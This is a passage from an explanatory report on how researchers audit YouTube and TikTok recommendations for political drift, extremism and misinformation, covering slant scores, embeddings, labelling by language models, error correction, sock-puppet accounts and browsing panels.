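Brown and colleagues used Reddit instead of Twitter. They started with about 1.3 million posts in political forums, such as those for supporters of Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump, that linked to YouTube videos. They built a table with a row for each video and a column for each forum, and filled in each cell according to how many votes the video received there. The final table covered about 74,000 videos and 685 forums. Correspondence analysis, a statistical method, then placed the videos along a line, putting videos popular in the same forums close together.

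Most videos never appear on Reddit, so in the last step the researchers trained a language model to predict a video's score from its title, channel name, description and tags. On 9,282 videos held back from training, the predictions correlated with the Reddit scores at 0.89. This shows that the model can reproduce the Reddit scores, but it doesn't show whether those scores measure ideology. To test that, the researchers asked people to place videos in seven bins from very liberal to very conservative. The average placements correlated with the model's scores at 0.66, but only after the researchers dropped non-political videos and those that split the human coders between left and right.

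Both techniques measure how one-sided a video's audience is, which is often a fair guide to its politics but a poor guide to how extreme it is. A senator's routine speech can score close to 1 if only conservatives share it, while a call to violence can score near 0 if opponents also share it in horror. Videos that promote self-harm have no obvious place on a left–right scale. Haroon and colleagues therefore also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had labelled as conspiracist, white-nationalist or similar. These channels made up a growing share of recommendations further along a chain, even though slant barely changed.

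### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model computes from a text, an image or a video, in such a way that similar items get similar lists. To compare two lists a and b, researchers commonly use cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Le Merrer's team used the same formula on simple counts of how often each video appeared in a feed, which requires no trained model. However, two feeds that show different recordings of the same nursery rhyme have nothing in common when compared by counts, although they would be close together when compared by embeddings.

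Real embeddings are too long to print, so here are four invented ones with three numbers each:

| Video | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Baking bread | (9, 1, 0) |
| Repairing a motorbike | (1, 9, 0) |
| Recovering from anorexia | (2, 0, 9) |
| Encouraging anorexia | (3, 0, 9) |

The similarity between the bread and motorbike videos is (9 × 1 + 1 × 9) / 82 = 0.22, so their distance is 0.78. The two anorexia videos share most of their vocabulary, so their distance is only about 0.005. By this measure, a feed that moves from bread to motorbikes changes much more than one that replaces the recovery video with the one that encourages anorexia, even though the first feed stays harmless and the second becomes far more dangerous.

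Researchers run into this when they look for harmful videos. Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) collected potentially harmful YouTube videos for *MetaHarm* partly through keyword searches. For terms related to suicide and self-injury, sorting by relevance favoured videos about prevention and treatment, so they relied more on the newest uploads. The opposite mismatch appeared in Le Merrer's walks, where children's videos moved a feed away from the mainstream faster than an Alt-right channel did.

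Researchers can validate a distance by having software group items by it and then comparing the groups with human labels. The 88% match between Le Merrer's three groups and the hand labels includes agreement by chance. Le Merrer and colleagues also report the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for this and is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. It was 0.75 when they treated all the right-wing channels as one category, and 0.32 when they kept the Intellectual Dark Web, the Alt-lite and the Alt-right separate.

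Researchers can still use embeddings to help measure extremity by labelling a few thousand videos and training a model to recognise which patterns in the embeddings go with the extreme ones. The model can then score millions more videos, but it will reproduce any mistakes in the labels.

### Labels from language models

Researchers now also label videos with large language models that accept both images and text. A prompt defines each kind of harm and supplies the video's title, description, transcript and some still frames, and the model returns a label. This is cheap. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) spent about $50 to label more than 5,000 videos twice, once from still frames and once from the full video.

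Jo and Wojcieszak compared three kinds of labeller on the same 19,422 YouTube videos: communication students they had trained, crowdworkers, and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The students called 78% of the videos harmful, the crowdworkers 65% and the model 54%. All three agreed that a video was harmful in 26% of cases and harmless in only 3%. The broad categories of harm probably explain some of the disagreement, since they included video-game footage, clickbait titles and celebrity gossip.

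GPT-4-Turbo was fairly consistent across three runs, scoring 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa. The crowdworkers scored 0.21 with one another. Because a labeller can be consistently wrong, Jo and Wojcieszak also took the students' labels as correct and calculated how well the model and the crowdworkers separated harmful from harmless videos, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model scored 0.70 and the crowdworkers 0.52, little better than guessing. The comparison was slightly unfair to the model because it received 15 images per video, while the people could watch the whole video, as Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak pointed out in *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024).

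Saffari and Pierri tested four models on 300 TikTok videos from France, Italy and Sweden. Two native speakers in each country labelled the videos separately and then settled their disagreements. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.42 with their final labels when given eight frames, the caption and a transcript, and 0.17 when given text alone. The task was hard for people too, since the native speakers' kappa with each other was 0.54 before they settled their disagreements.

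The input format also changed the results. On the same 5,108 videos, Gemini flagged 29.7% as harmful from frames and text but 33.6% from the full video. Switching from frames and text to full video partway through a study would therefore raise the measured share of harmful videos by about four percentage points, even if the videos TikTok recommended stayed the same. Gemini's safety filter also prevented it from labeling about 1% of the videos. Where Saffari and Pierri could trace these failures to a topic, nudity and sexual content were the most affected, so the method undercounts some of the most explicit material.

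GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash are no longer leading models, and newer ones may do better. But *Beyond the Explicit* (2026), a paper from November, says short videos are challenging for models such as Qwen3-VL because the harm in them is often implicit.

### Measures of drift

With a label or score for each video, researchers can look for drift, the subject of audits such as Pecher, Tuna and colleagues' *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). The simplest measure is the change in exposure share, which is the late share minus the early share. Gareth's feed went from 1% to 6% extreme, a change of five percentage points. Some researchers instead divide the late share by the early share, which gives a sixfold increase for Gareth. A ratio needs the starting share beside it, because a ratio of 1.5 can mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 0.2% to 0.3%.

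If the researchers have a share for every week, they can fit a straight line through the shares and report its slope, the average change per week. One odd week then matters less than it would in a comparison of the first week with the last. But a slope is misleading when the change is sudden. In Le Merrer's experiment, the share of children's videos jumped within the first three videos and then levelled off. A straight line through all 20 videos would wrongly show a steady increase.

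The remaining measures are easier to follow with a small feed. Here are eight videos that a site showed an invented user on one day and eight that it showed a month later:

| Topic | First day | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Baking | 2 | 0 |
| Guitars | 2 | 0 |
| Football | 2 | 2 |
| Fuel tax | 2 | 6 |

Entropy measures variety. If p is the share of each topic, then

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

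On the first day, each of the four topics has a share of 0.25, and the entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible with four topics. A month later, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits. A feed with only one topic would have an entropy of 0. Falling entropy is a sign of repetition, but it doesn't show which topic took over, and entropy stays the same when a feed replaces all its baking with the same amount of gardening.

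A divergence between the early and late feeds does detect that swap. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the two feeds pooled with equal weight, minus the average of their separate entropies. It is 0 if the feeds have the same mix of topics and 1 if they have no topic in common. For the feed in the table, it is 0.34. It doesn't measure the direction of change, so a feed that became milder could get the same value as one that became more extreme. Models of preference change also use distances, but between whole paths of preferences over time.

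The stance balance measures whether a feed takes sides. If A videos support one side of an issue and B support the other,

stance balance = (A − B) / (A + B)

The balance runs from −1 to 1 and has the same form as the slant formula, but it counts videos in a feed instead of landmarks that sharers follow. If one of the two fuel-tax videos on the first day opposes the tax and the other defends it, the balance is 0. If five oppose it and one defends it a month later, the balance is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The formula leaves out neutral videos, and when no videos defend the tax, one video against it gives the same score of 1 as a hundred.

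This user's feed has become narrower and more one-sided. But if all five videos against the tax are calm talks by economists, the exposure share of extreme videos is still zero and there has been no escalation.

### When the labels are wrong

All these measures depend on correct labels. Suppose a labeller, human or software, catches 90% of extreme videos but wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 100 of the 10,000 videos in a feed are extreme, the true share is 1%. The labeller flags 90 of those and 495 of the other 9,900, so the measured share is 5.9%. If the true share rises to 3%, the labeller flags 270 of the 300 extreme videos and 485 of the other 9,700, so the measured share is 7.6%. The measured share rises by less than a third when the true share triples.

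A researcher who knows both error rates can work backwards. If s is the fraction of extreme videos that the labeller catches and f is the fraction of other videos that it wrongly flags, then

reported share = s × true share + f × (1 − true share)

and therefore

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

With the unrounded figures, (5.85% − 5%) / 0.85 gives 1% and (7.55% − 5%) / 0.85 gives 3%.

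The correction depends on an accurate estimate of f. If the researcher uses 4% when the real figure is 5%, the first result comes out at 2.2% instead of 1%, and with 6% it comes out below zero. To estimate f to within one percentage point, the researcher has to check roughly 1,800 non-extreme videos by hand. The change between two dates is easier to estimate, because subtracting one reported share from the other cancels f. The reported share rose by 1.7 points, and dividing that by 0.85 gives the true rise of 2 points.

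Many collections of labelled videos contain too few harmless ones to estimate f well. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) used a set of about 19,000 YouTube videos, of which only 14.9% were harmless. On that mix, 99% of the videos flagged by the 90%-and-5% labeller would be harmful, compared with 15% (90 of 585) in the feed with a true share of 1%. The set also left out videos on which the crowdworkers and the trained students disagreed, which are likely to be hard to label.

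Real rates can be much worse than 90% and 5%. Of the 290 videos for which Saffari and Pierri could compare Gemini with the settled human labels, 100 were harmful. Gemini caught 52 of these and wrongly flagged 24 of the other 190, so s is 52% and f is about 13%. Dividing by the difference between them, 0.39, makes any sampling error in the reported share about two and a half times larger.

Saffari and Pierri used a different correction. They multiplied each country's reported share by the labeller's precision, the fraction of its flags that are correct, and divided by s. This raised the figures for France by half and those for Sweden by about a fifth, so a reported 30% would become 45% in France and 36% in Sweden. The method works if precision is the same in the feed as in the test sample, but precision depends on how common harmful videos are. In the invented feed, it rises from 15% to 36%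 as the true share goes from 1% to 3%. A team that measured precision in the late feed and applied it to the early one would estimate the early share at 2.3% instead of 1% and miss most of the increase.

Neither correction works if the error rates change along with the feed. For example, a labeller might wrongly flag 2% of harmless cookery videos but 12% of harmless political ones. If a feed contains only harmless cookery and political videos, and the political share goes from 10% to 50%, the reported share of extreme videos rises from 3% to 7%. To account for this, researchers need to check random samples from both the early and the late feed by hand and estimate the error rates separately for each. Saffari and Pierri's reference sample mixed videos from ordinary scrolling with videos from searches for harmful terms, and they acknowledge that Gemini's error rate may have differed between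 the two.

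## Test accounts that build up a viewing history on YouTube

The crawlers that mapped YouTube in 2019 had no viewing history, so they recorded what the site recommends to a new viewer. Someone who had watched tax videos for ten weeks would have seen different recommendations. To study these, researchers use test accounts, also called sock puppets. These are automated browsers that first watch a chosen set of videos and then record what YouTube recommends.

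### How a test account works

In the training stage, the software opens a fresh browser and plays videos of one kind, such as videos claiming that NASA staged the moon landing. In the testing stage, it opens the homepage and records the recommendations. Often it then plays a starting video and follows a chain of "up next" recommendations, the videos that YouTube would play automatically. The browser doesn't have to be signed in, since YouTube can use cookies to keep track of the viewing history.

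Two such browsers can start at the same time, in the same city and with the same settings, and differ only in what they have watched. A consistent difference in their recommendations must come from their viewing histories. Haroon and colleagues point out that researchers can't draw this conclusion from records of real people's viewing, because the recommender's influence is mixed up with the viewer's own choices.

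Even identical accounts don't get identical recommendations, so researchers also compare control accounts with the same history to measure how much the lists vary by chance. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, found that repeated runs with the same settings shared only about 70% of their recommended videos. If two accounts with different histories share 65%, the histories have made little difference, whereas an overlap of 20% would point to a large effect.

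Tomlein and colleagues dealt with this noise by running ten accounts on each topic. They chose a training length of 40 videos because, in trial runs, the recommendations sometimes changed after 20 videos and sometimes only after 30 or more. Each account waited 20 minutes after every search, because earlier researchers had found that one search can affect the results of the next for about 11 minutes.

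### A hundred thousand accounts

In their 2023 audit, Haroon and colleagues trained more than 100,000 accounts, each on one of their five bands of political slant, from very left to very right. Each account watched 100 videos picked at random from its band, for 30 seconds each. The team then recorded the account's homepage and followed a chain of up-next recommendations for 20 videos. None of the accounts were signed in, because Google asks for a phone number and the team couldn't supply one for each account.

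The homepages reflected the training. The first recommendation came from the account's own band 58% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% of the time for very-right ones. Across the first eight recommendations, roughly what a visitor sees without scrolling, the figures fell to 33.6% and 48%. About 16% of the first recommendations to very-left accounts were right or very right, and about 8% of those to very-right accounts were left or very left.

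So the very-right accounts had more one-sided homepages, and other results also showed a skew to the right. Accounts trained on centrist videos got a right or very-right video as their first recommendation 44% of the time and a centrist one 30%. The team also gave more than thirty accounts a balanced history, with 40% of the videos very left, 40% very right and the rest centrist, and these accounts' homepages leaned heavily to the right.

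Haroon and colleagues take this as a sign of right-wing bias in YouTube's algorithm. But a recommender without political bias could produce the same pattern if YouTube had more right-wing political videos than left-wing ones, or if the right-wing ones were more popular with viewers of every kind. The test accounts can't separate these explanations because they record which videos were recommended, not which were available to recommend.

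Each chain tracked an account as it kept watching, starting from a video picked at random from the training collection. For very-right accounts, the share of very-right videos peaked at the first step, at 1.7 times its starting level, and was 1.37 times that level at the end of the chain. For very-left accounts, the share of very-left videos stayed roughly the same.

A growing share of very-right videos may mean only that accounts are shown more of the same, rather than more extreme videos. To look for escalation, the team averaged the slant scores of the very-right videos at each step of the very-right accounts' chains. The average rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. For very-left accounts, it moved from −0.75 to −0.79. Accounts in the three middle bands showed no such movement.

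These shifts are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but with this many accounts almost any difference would be significant. Suppose the scores of very-right videos typically vary by 0.1 around their average. If we compare 50 videos from the start of the chains with 50 from the end, chance alone will often produce a difference of about 0.02. With 5,000 videos at each end, a difference of 0.02 is ten times larger than the typical chance difference, so the shift is almost certainly real, but it is just as small. Haroon and colleagues call the changes small and unlikely to matter for democracy.

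In the abstract of their 2022 preprint, Haroon and colleagues wrote that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". In the 2023 version, they reported no "meaningful increases" in extremity, wording that fits the numbers better.

Slant is a poor measure of extremity, but the team also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had placed in categories such as "Alt-right", "Conspiracy" and "QAnon". The exposure share of these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, although no account had watched them in training. It then fell, possibly because the lists cover fewer of the channels that appear late in a chain. About 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such channel, ranging from 32% of left and centre accounts to 40% of very-right ones. A small share at each step can produce a figure this high, since a 2% chance at each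 of 20 steps gives a 33% chance of at least one encounter.

This is better evidence of escalation than the slant scores, but the list is broad. It includes the "Socialist", "Religious Conservative" and "Anti-SJW" categories and the whole Intellectual Dark Web, so it counts Joe Rogan's podcast alongside white nationalists. A doubling of the total could come mostly from the milder categories.

### Conspiracy theories and the videos that debunk them

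Researchers can train accounts on any subject. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024), for example, describes accounts trained on videos about abortion. The method is well suited to studying misinformation because human labellers can check a video's claims against the facts, which they can't do with its political slant.

In March 2021, Tomlein and colleagues used test accounts to study five conspiracy theories on YouTube: that the American authorities were behind the September 11 attacks or knew of them in advance, that the moon landing was fake, that aircraft trails ("chemtrails") contain dangerous chemicals, that the earth is flat and that vaccines cause diseases such as autism. Each account watched 40 videos promoting one theory, for up to half an hour per video, and then 40 videos debunking it. The team wanted to know whether the debunking videos would undo the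 effect of the first 40.

The researchers watched 2,914 of the videos that came up and scored each one as promoting a conspiracy theory (1), debunking it (−1) or neither (0). The table gives the average score, at three points, of the top ten recommendations shown beside the videos the accounts were watching. Higher scores mean more misinformation.

| Topic | At the start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
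|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

Watching conspiracy videos made the recommendations clearly worse on only two of the five topics. The share of recommended videos that promoted conspiracy theories rose from 14% to 43% for the September 11 topic and from 2% to 13% for vaccines. The small rises for chemtrails and the flat earth could be due to chance, and the moon-landing score improved. Search results didn't get worse on any topic.

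After the accounts watched the debunking videos, the September 11 share fell back to 13% and the vaccine share to zero. For the flat earth topic, the main change was a rise in debunking videos from 16% to 48% of recommendations. Tomlein and colleagues concluded that a viewer can "burst" a bubble of misinformation by watching videos that refute it.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks in the table, because the last two columns differ in more than viewing history. The researchers collected recommendations from the pages of the videos the accounts were watching, which were conspiracy videos in the middle column and debunking videos in the last. YouTube may recommend more debunking videos beside a debunking video, whatever the viewer has watched before. Chandio's team later found that the current video affects recommendations more than history does. The first two columns don't have this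 problem, since both come from the pages of conspiracy videos. The researchers could have avoided it in the last column too by opening the same video at all three points.

Homepage recommendations help separate the effect of an account's history from that of the current video, because no video is playing there. A follow-up by Ivan Srba and others from the same group, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2022), added homepage results. In the recommendations beside videos, debunking again undid most of the effect, but the shift came right after the first debunking video, as one would expect from a response to the current video rather than a gradual change in the account's profile. On the homepage, the September 11 recommendations did not recover. This suggests that the effect of a few weeks' worth of conspiracy viewing can persist after an equal amount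 of debunking, though the homepage labels came partly from software and are less reliable than the hand labels. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) tested ways to clean up a feed other than changing what one watches, such as disliking recommended videos.

Tomlein and colleagues also compared their results with an audit that Eslam Hussein and colleagues had run in mid-2019 on the same five topics. They expected to find less misinformation, given YouTube's promises, but the overall amount had hardly changed. Recommendations about the moon landing had improved, but those about vaccines had got worse, with the share of debunking videos falling from 29% to 9%. YouTube's claim of a 70% fall in watch time for borderline videos could still be true, because part of that fall came before the 2019 audit and an account that has just watched 40 conspiracy videos is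 not a typical viewer. Some changes had nothing to do with the recommender. Results for "chemtrails" shifted partly because the singer Lana Del Rey had released a song with the word in its title.

### Real accounts, fixed clicks

Even a carefully trained test account has only a few hours or days of artificial history, while a real person has years. Brown and colleagues therefore studied real accounts. In autumn 2020 they recruited 1,639 American YouTube users, who installed a browser plug-in that recorded their recommendations while they were logged in to their own accounts. Each participant started from one of 24 assigned videos, some political and some not.

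The team then randomly split the participants into two groups. The first group clicked on whichever recommendation looked most interesting. The second followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation, so their tastes could affect the recommendations only through the history already in their accounts. If Republicans in the second group still got more conservative videos than the rest of that group, the recommender would be sorting people by their viewing history. If the gap appeared only in the first group, it would come from what people clicked during the session.

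It was small and appeared only in the free-choice group. Brown and colleagues conclude that users' own behaviour was the main cause of YouTube's mild echo chambers (recommendations that match a person's existing politics).

In both groups, the slant of the current video strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations. Among earlier videos, only the last two or so had much influence. As people continued, the range of their recommendations narrowed, and the average moved toward moderately conservative videos for both Democrats and Republicans. This report calls that pattern repetition without escalation. Haroon's team saw a similar shift to the right with centrist accounts, which makes it less likely that either team's way of scoring videos produced the shift.

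Brown's finding about echo chambers seems to conflict with Haroon's results, but both make sense if YouTube relied mainly on a person's history for the homepage and mainly on the current video for the list beside it. Haroon's accounts got very different recommendations depending on their history, and the difference was strongest on the homepage. Brown's participants were clicking through the recommendations beside a video that somebody else had chosen, so the experiment can't rule out an echo chamber on the homepage. One session also can't fully separate the user's influence from the recommender's, because a real account's history is the product of years of recommendations and clicks.

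In an earlier analysis, the team looked for exceptions to these averages among 527 participants, who all followed fixed rules for 20 clicks. They described the results in *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, an article for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. They defined a "rabbit hole" as recommendations that became both narrow and extreme, with an average further left or right than 95% of all the recommendations in the study. This happened to 14 participants, or about 3%. On a site of YouTube's size, 3% would be millions of people, but an assigned route through 20 videos is a poor guide to how many viewers end up in a rabbit hole by themselves. The earlier analysis also found a very small echo chamber under the fixed rules, which did not appear in the larger 2026 study.

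These findings describe YouTube in 2020 and 2021, or in Haroon's case no later than 2023. Brown's study came out in 2026, but the YouTube recommendations it examined were already six years old.

### Russian videos in Kyrgyzstan

The audits so far looked for content that researchers considered extreme or false. Parents in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, had a different concern, telling researchers that YouTube was teaching their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. The videos were mostly cartoons and bloggers, which evaluators would be unlikely to call borderline. Over eight months with 15 families, the researchers saw children watch 74 videos, 70 of them in Russian. One family blocked the popular Russian bloggers, hoping for more Kyrgyz videos, but the children then watched almost everything in English.

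Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, used test accounts to check whether YouTube was responsible. They ran the browsers on computers inside Kyrgyzstan, set Kyrgyz as the preferred language, and paid students in Bishkek to label the language of 10,741 videos. The labellers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, far above the scores labellers usually reach when labelling harm.

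New visitors in Bishkek saw about as many Russian as Kyrgyz videos on YouTube's homepage. So did new visitors in Kochkor, a village in a region where only 0.06% of people are native Russian speakers. Searches for Kyrgyz words mostly returned Kyrgyz videos. But many things children search for, such as Minecraft and Harry Potter, are spelled the same in both languages, and for words like these the odds of a Russian result were nearly five times the odds of a Kyrgyz one.

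To test the recommendations, the team trained accounts on ten videos each and then had them browse at random for eight steps. Accounts trained on Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian videos, and those trained on Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz ones. Accounts trained on Kyrgyz children's videos also started with mostly Kyrgyz recommendations, but by the eighth step English videos and videos without words each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones. The recommendations drifted without repetition or escalation, which matches what happened to the family that blocked the bloggers.

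The parents were partly right. YouTube did lead young viewers of Kyrgyz cartoons away from Kyrgyz, but the significant differences Escher and colleagues report for accounts that watched those cartoons involve English and wordless videos. The shift toward Russian appeared in search and in accounts that had already watched Russian cartoons. A lack of Kyrgyz material can't be the whole explanation, since two channels alone offered more than 1,300 hours of it for children. Popularity might explain the shift, but the researchers leave the mechanism open.

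They also found that starting with Kyrgyz videos for adults helped. When an account watched ten of these and then ten Kyrgyz children's videos, as if a parent had handed a child their phone, Kyrgyz stayed the most common language at all eight steps. Many of the extra recommendations were Kyrgyz films that might suit both adults and children.

Whether the Russian videos count as unwanted depends on whom a researcher asks. The parents didn't want them, but many of the children did, and some of them told the researchers they were ashamed of how they spoke Kyrgyz. A recommender that learns from what children watch can't detect the parents' objection. If YouTube surveyed these viewers about their satisfaction, as it does elsewhere, the results would probably favour Russian too.

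### Nobody clicks by a fixed rule

The main objection to all these audits is that no real person behaves like the accounts in them. An account might watch 100 political videos in a row for 30 seconds each, or click the second recommendation 20 times, while real people skip videos, search, subscribe and stop watching. Tomlein's accounts never liked a video or left a comment. Haroon's always watched what came up next, so, as Haroon and colleagues acknowledge, their results show what would happen to users who followed the recommendations.

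Defenders of the method reply that it measures the system's tendency, not the typical user's experience. Because the test account follows a fixed rule and has no tastes of its own, a researcher can attribute a change to the recommender. This is a good answer when the question is what YouTube recommends in response to a given history. The small shifts in Haroon's chains are informative for the same reason. If 20 accepted recommendations in a row barely change the slant, autoplay alone is unlikely to turn a conservative into an extremist in one sitting.

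But an account that follows a fixed rule doesn't test the worst case. Suppose one of ten recommendations on a page is extreme. An account that always takes the first will play it about one time in ten, while a viewer curious about extreme content will pick it every time, and the next page will then offer more like it. In Brown's study, the gap between Republicans and others appeared only in the group that chose freely, which shows that clicks can matter in this way. An audit with passive accounts would miss an effect that occurs only when a viewer chooses extreme videos and the recommender responds by offering more.

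The reply also doesn't justify treating counts of accounts as counts of people. Haroon and colleagues write in their abstract that "over 36.1% of users" encounter problematic channels, but the figure is for test accounts, a fifth of which had watched only very-right videos. Very few real viewers have a history like that. Other researchers have made the histories more realistic by building bots that replay what real people watched, but measuring the share of viewers who encounter such channels requires records of the viewers themselves.

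## What real viewers watched, and what they would have watched without recommendations

A browsing panel is a group of people who agree to have their web or app use recorded, often for payment. Researchers can learn things from panels that they can't learn from test accounts, such as how many people watch extreme videos, how long they spend on them and which page they came from.

### What a panel records and what it misses

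Software on each panel member's computer logs the address of every page they open and the time they open it. A YouTube address contains a code for the video, so researchers can look up the channel and check whether it is on a list of far-right channels. They use the term "referrer" for the page a person viewed just before a video. If Gareth had belonged to a panel, the log would have shown that he reached the secret-committee channel from his email and not from another video.

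The main panel studies of YouTube covered only desktop browsers, so they missed everything people watched on their phones. A log of web addresses shows what people opened but not the recommendations they ignored, and researchers need those recommendations to calculate an exposure share. A browser extension can save the whole page, including the recommendations, but researchers have to persuade people to install it.

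Heavy viewers of extremist videos are also rare. If six people in a thousand do most of the viewing, a panel of 1,000 would include about six of them, too few to support any firm conclusion, while a panel of 300,000 would include about 1,800.

### More than 300,000 Americans, 2016 to 2019

The first large study of this kind was *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), by the computational social scientist Homa Hosseinmardi and five co-authors. It used records from 2016 to 2019 for a representative panel of more than 300,000 Americans. The panel members had viewed nearly 10 million different videos, according to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the study. The researchers labelled almost a thousand political channels as far left, left, centre, right, far right or "anti-woke", then looked for signs of the recommender's influence in three places.

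They first compared what people watched on YouTube with what they read elsewhere, and found that the two were strongly correlated. If YouTube were creating an appetite for far-right material, its users should watch more of it there than their other browsing would suggest. The correlation instead fits the idea that people brought their politics with them, but it would also appear if people discovered the far right on YouTube and then began reading far-right websites.

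The researchers then checked how people reached far-right videos. About 36% of views came straight after another YouTube video, and nearly 55% came from outside links, searches or YouTube's homepage. The Pennsylvania summary presents the 55% as evidence that recommendations were only one of several routes. But YouTube's recommender also fills the homepage, so some of those views came from recommendations too. The 36% isn't a clean measure of recommendations either, because people can move from one video to the next through a playlist or a link in the description.

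The last test measured how viewing changed within sessions, meaning runs of YouTube pages viewed close together. If recommendations led people step by step to extreme videos, far-right viewing should have become more common late in a session, after more chances to follow a recommendation. Instead, all six kinds of political video, including far-right, became less common, because people in long sessions moved toward material other than news. So the panel showed no escalation within the average session.

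One pattern could have come from the recommender. People who watched two, three or four highly partisan videos in quick succession went on to watch more of them later. They may have developed an interest, or YouTube may have responded by recommending more such videos. A log of web addresses can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A rule for rabbit holes

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record the videos people watched on YouTube and the recommendations shown beside each one. They followed 1,181 American adults between July and December 2020, for a median of 133 days each.

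The people most likely to watch extremist videos were the hardest to observe, because they were less likely to install the extension. The team drew on 4,000 survey respondents, including 1,000 chosen for their high racial or gender resentment. Only 97 of those 1,000 installed the extension, compared with 778 of the 2,000 people in the nationally representative group. Trump voters made up 33% of the full sample but 19% of those with the extension, even after weighting.

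Chen and colleagues combined lists from earlier researchers, journalists and campaign groups to identify 322 "alternative" channels and 290 "extremist" ones. The alternative channels included those of Steven Crowder and Candace Owens, and the extremist channels included that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. They classed Joe Rogan's channel as alternative, and it accounted for more than a fifth of the time people spent on that category.

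They then defined a rabbit hole precisely, which previous critics of YouTube had rarely done. A visit to a video had to meet four conditions to count as one. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
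| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

About 0.01% of visits met all four criteria. Visits that ended at an extremist channel made up 0.002% of the total and involved 1% of participants.

The second condition makes this a measure of escalation, so someone who watched fifty alternative videos in a row, all by following recommendations, would count once at most. The last two conditions keep the rule from counting recommendations of channels people already subscribed to, but they also exclude viewing that happens after someone subscribes. If a recommendation led a man to a channel, and he subscribed and watched 200 of its videos, the study would record one rabbit hole and 200 views by a subscriber. The 0.01% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often people entered a rabbit hole in late 2020, but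 not of how much viewing followed.

Recommendations for alternative and extremist channels were very rare beside mainstream news and other ordinary videos. But 48% of the recommendations beside alternative videos led to alternative channels, and 41% of those beside extremist videos led to extremist channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel received 45% of all recommendations for extremist videos. The other 55% went to people who, as far as the researchers could tell, subscribed to none. Many of them were probably watching an alternative or extremist video at the time, since such recommendations hardly appeared anywhere else.

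### Who was watching

Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel during the study, and 6% watched any from an extremist one. Among these viewers, the median viewing time was about a minute a week for alternative videos and less for extremist ones. But 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Viewing was concentrated in a small group, but the exact degree is uncertain because 0.6% of this sample is about seven people, and the margin of error runs from zero to 4.6%.

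The heaviest viewers of alternative channels watched a median of 29 hours of YouTube a week across all channels, compared with 12 minutes for all participants.

In 2018, two years before researchers recorded their viewing, most participants answered questions about women and Black Americans, including whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. Chen and colleagues estimated that a person with the lowest score for hostile sexism would spend about 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels, and a person with the highest score 383 minutes. For extremist channels, the figures were 0.08 and 51 minutes. These estimates are very rough, and the range for the 383 minutes is 76 to 1,933. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not after the researchers accounted for hostile sexism. In Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube*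 (2023), co-author Brendan Nyhan said they read this as "suggesting that people are seeking this content out".

Subscription data support this reading. People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of alternative views and 85% of extremist views, compared with 62% for mainstream news. Links from other websites are weaker evidence, since they led to about half of the views of alternative and extremist videos but also to 41% of the views of ordinary videos. The kinds of websites differed more. Fringe social networks such as Gab and 4chan have few users, yet 9.3% of extremist views came immediately after a visit to one.

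### Bots that copy a real person

Neither panel could show what the same people would have watched if they had left the choice to YouTube. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to find out by combining a panel with test accounts. The panel was a new one, with 87,988 Americans who used desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022. The experiment worked like this:

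1. The researchers took 120 consecutive videos from one panel member's history.
2. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account with its history wiped, played the first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube now had four viewers with identical records.
3. For the next 60 videos, one bot, the control, went on playing what the real person had watched.
4. The other three stopped copying and followed recommendations by rule. One always played the first video in the list beside the current one, one picked at random from the top 30 in that list, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
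5. The researchers scored the videos for partisanship and subtracted each rule-following bot's score from the control's.

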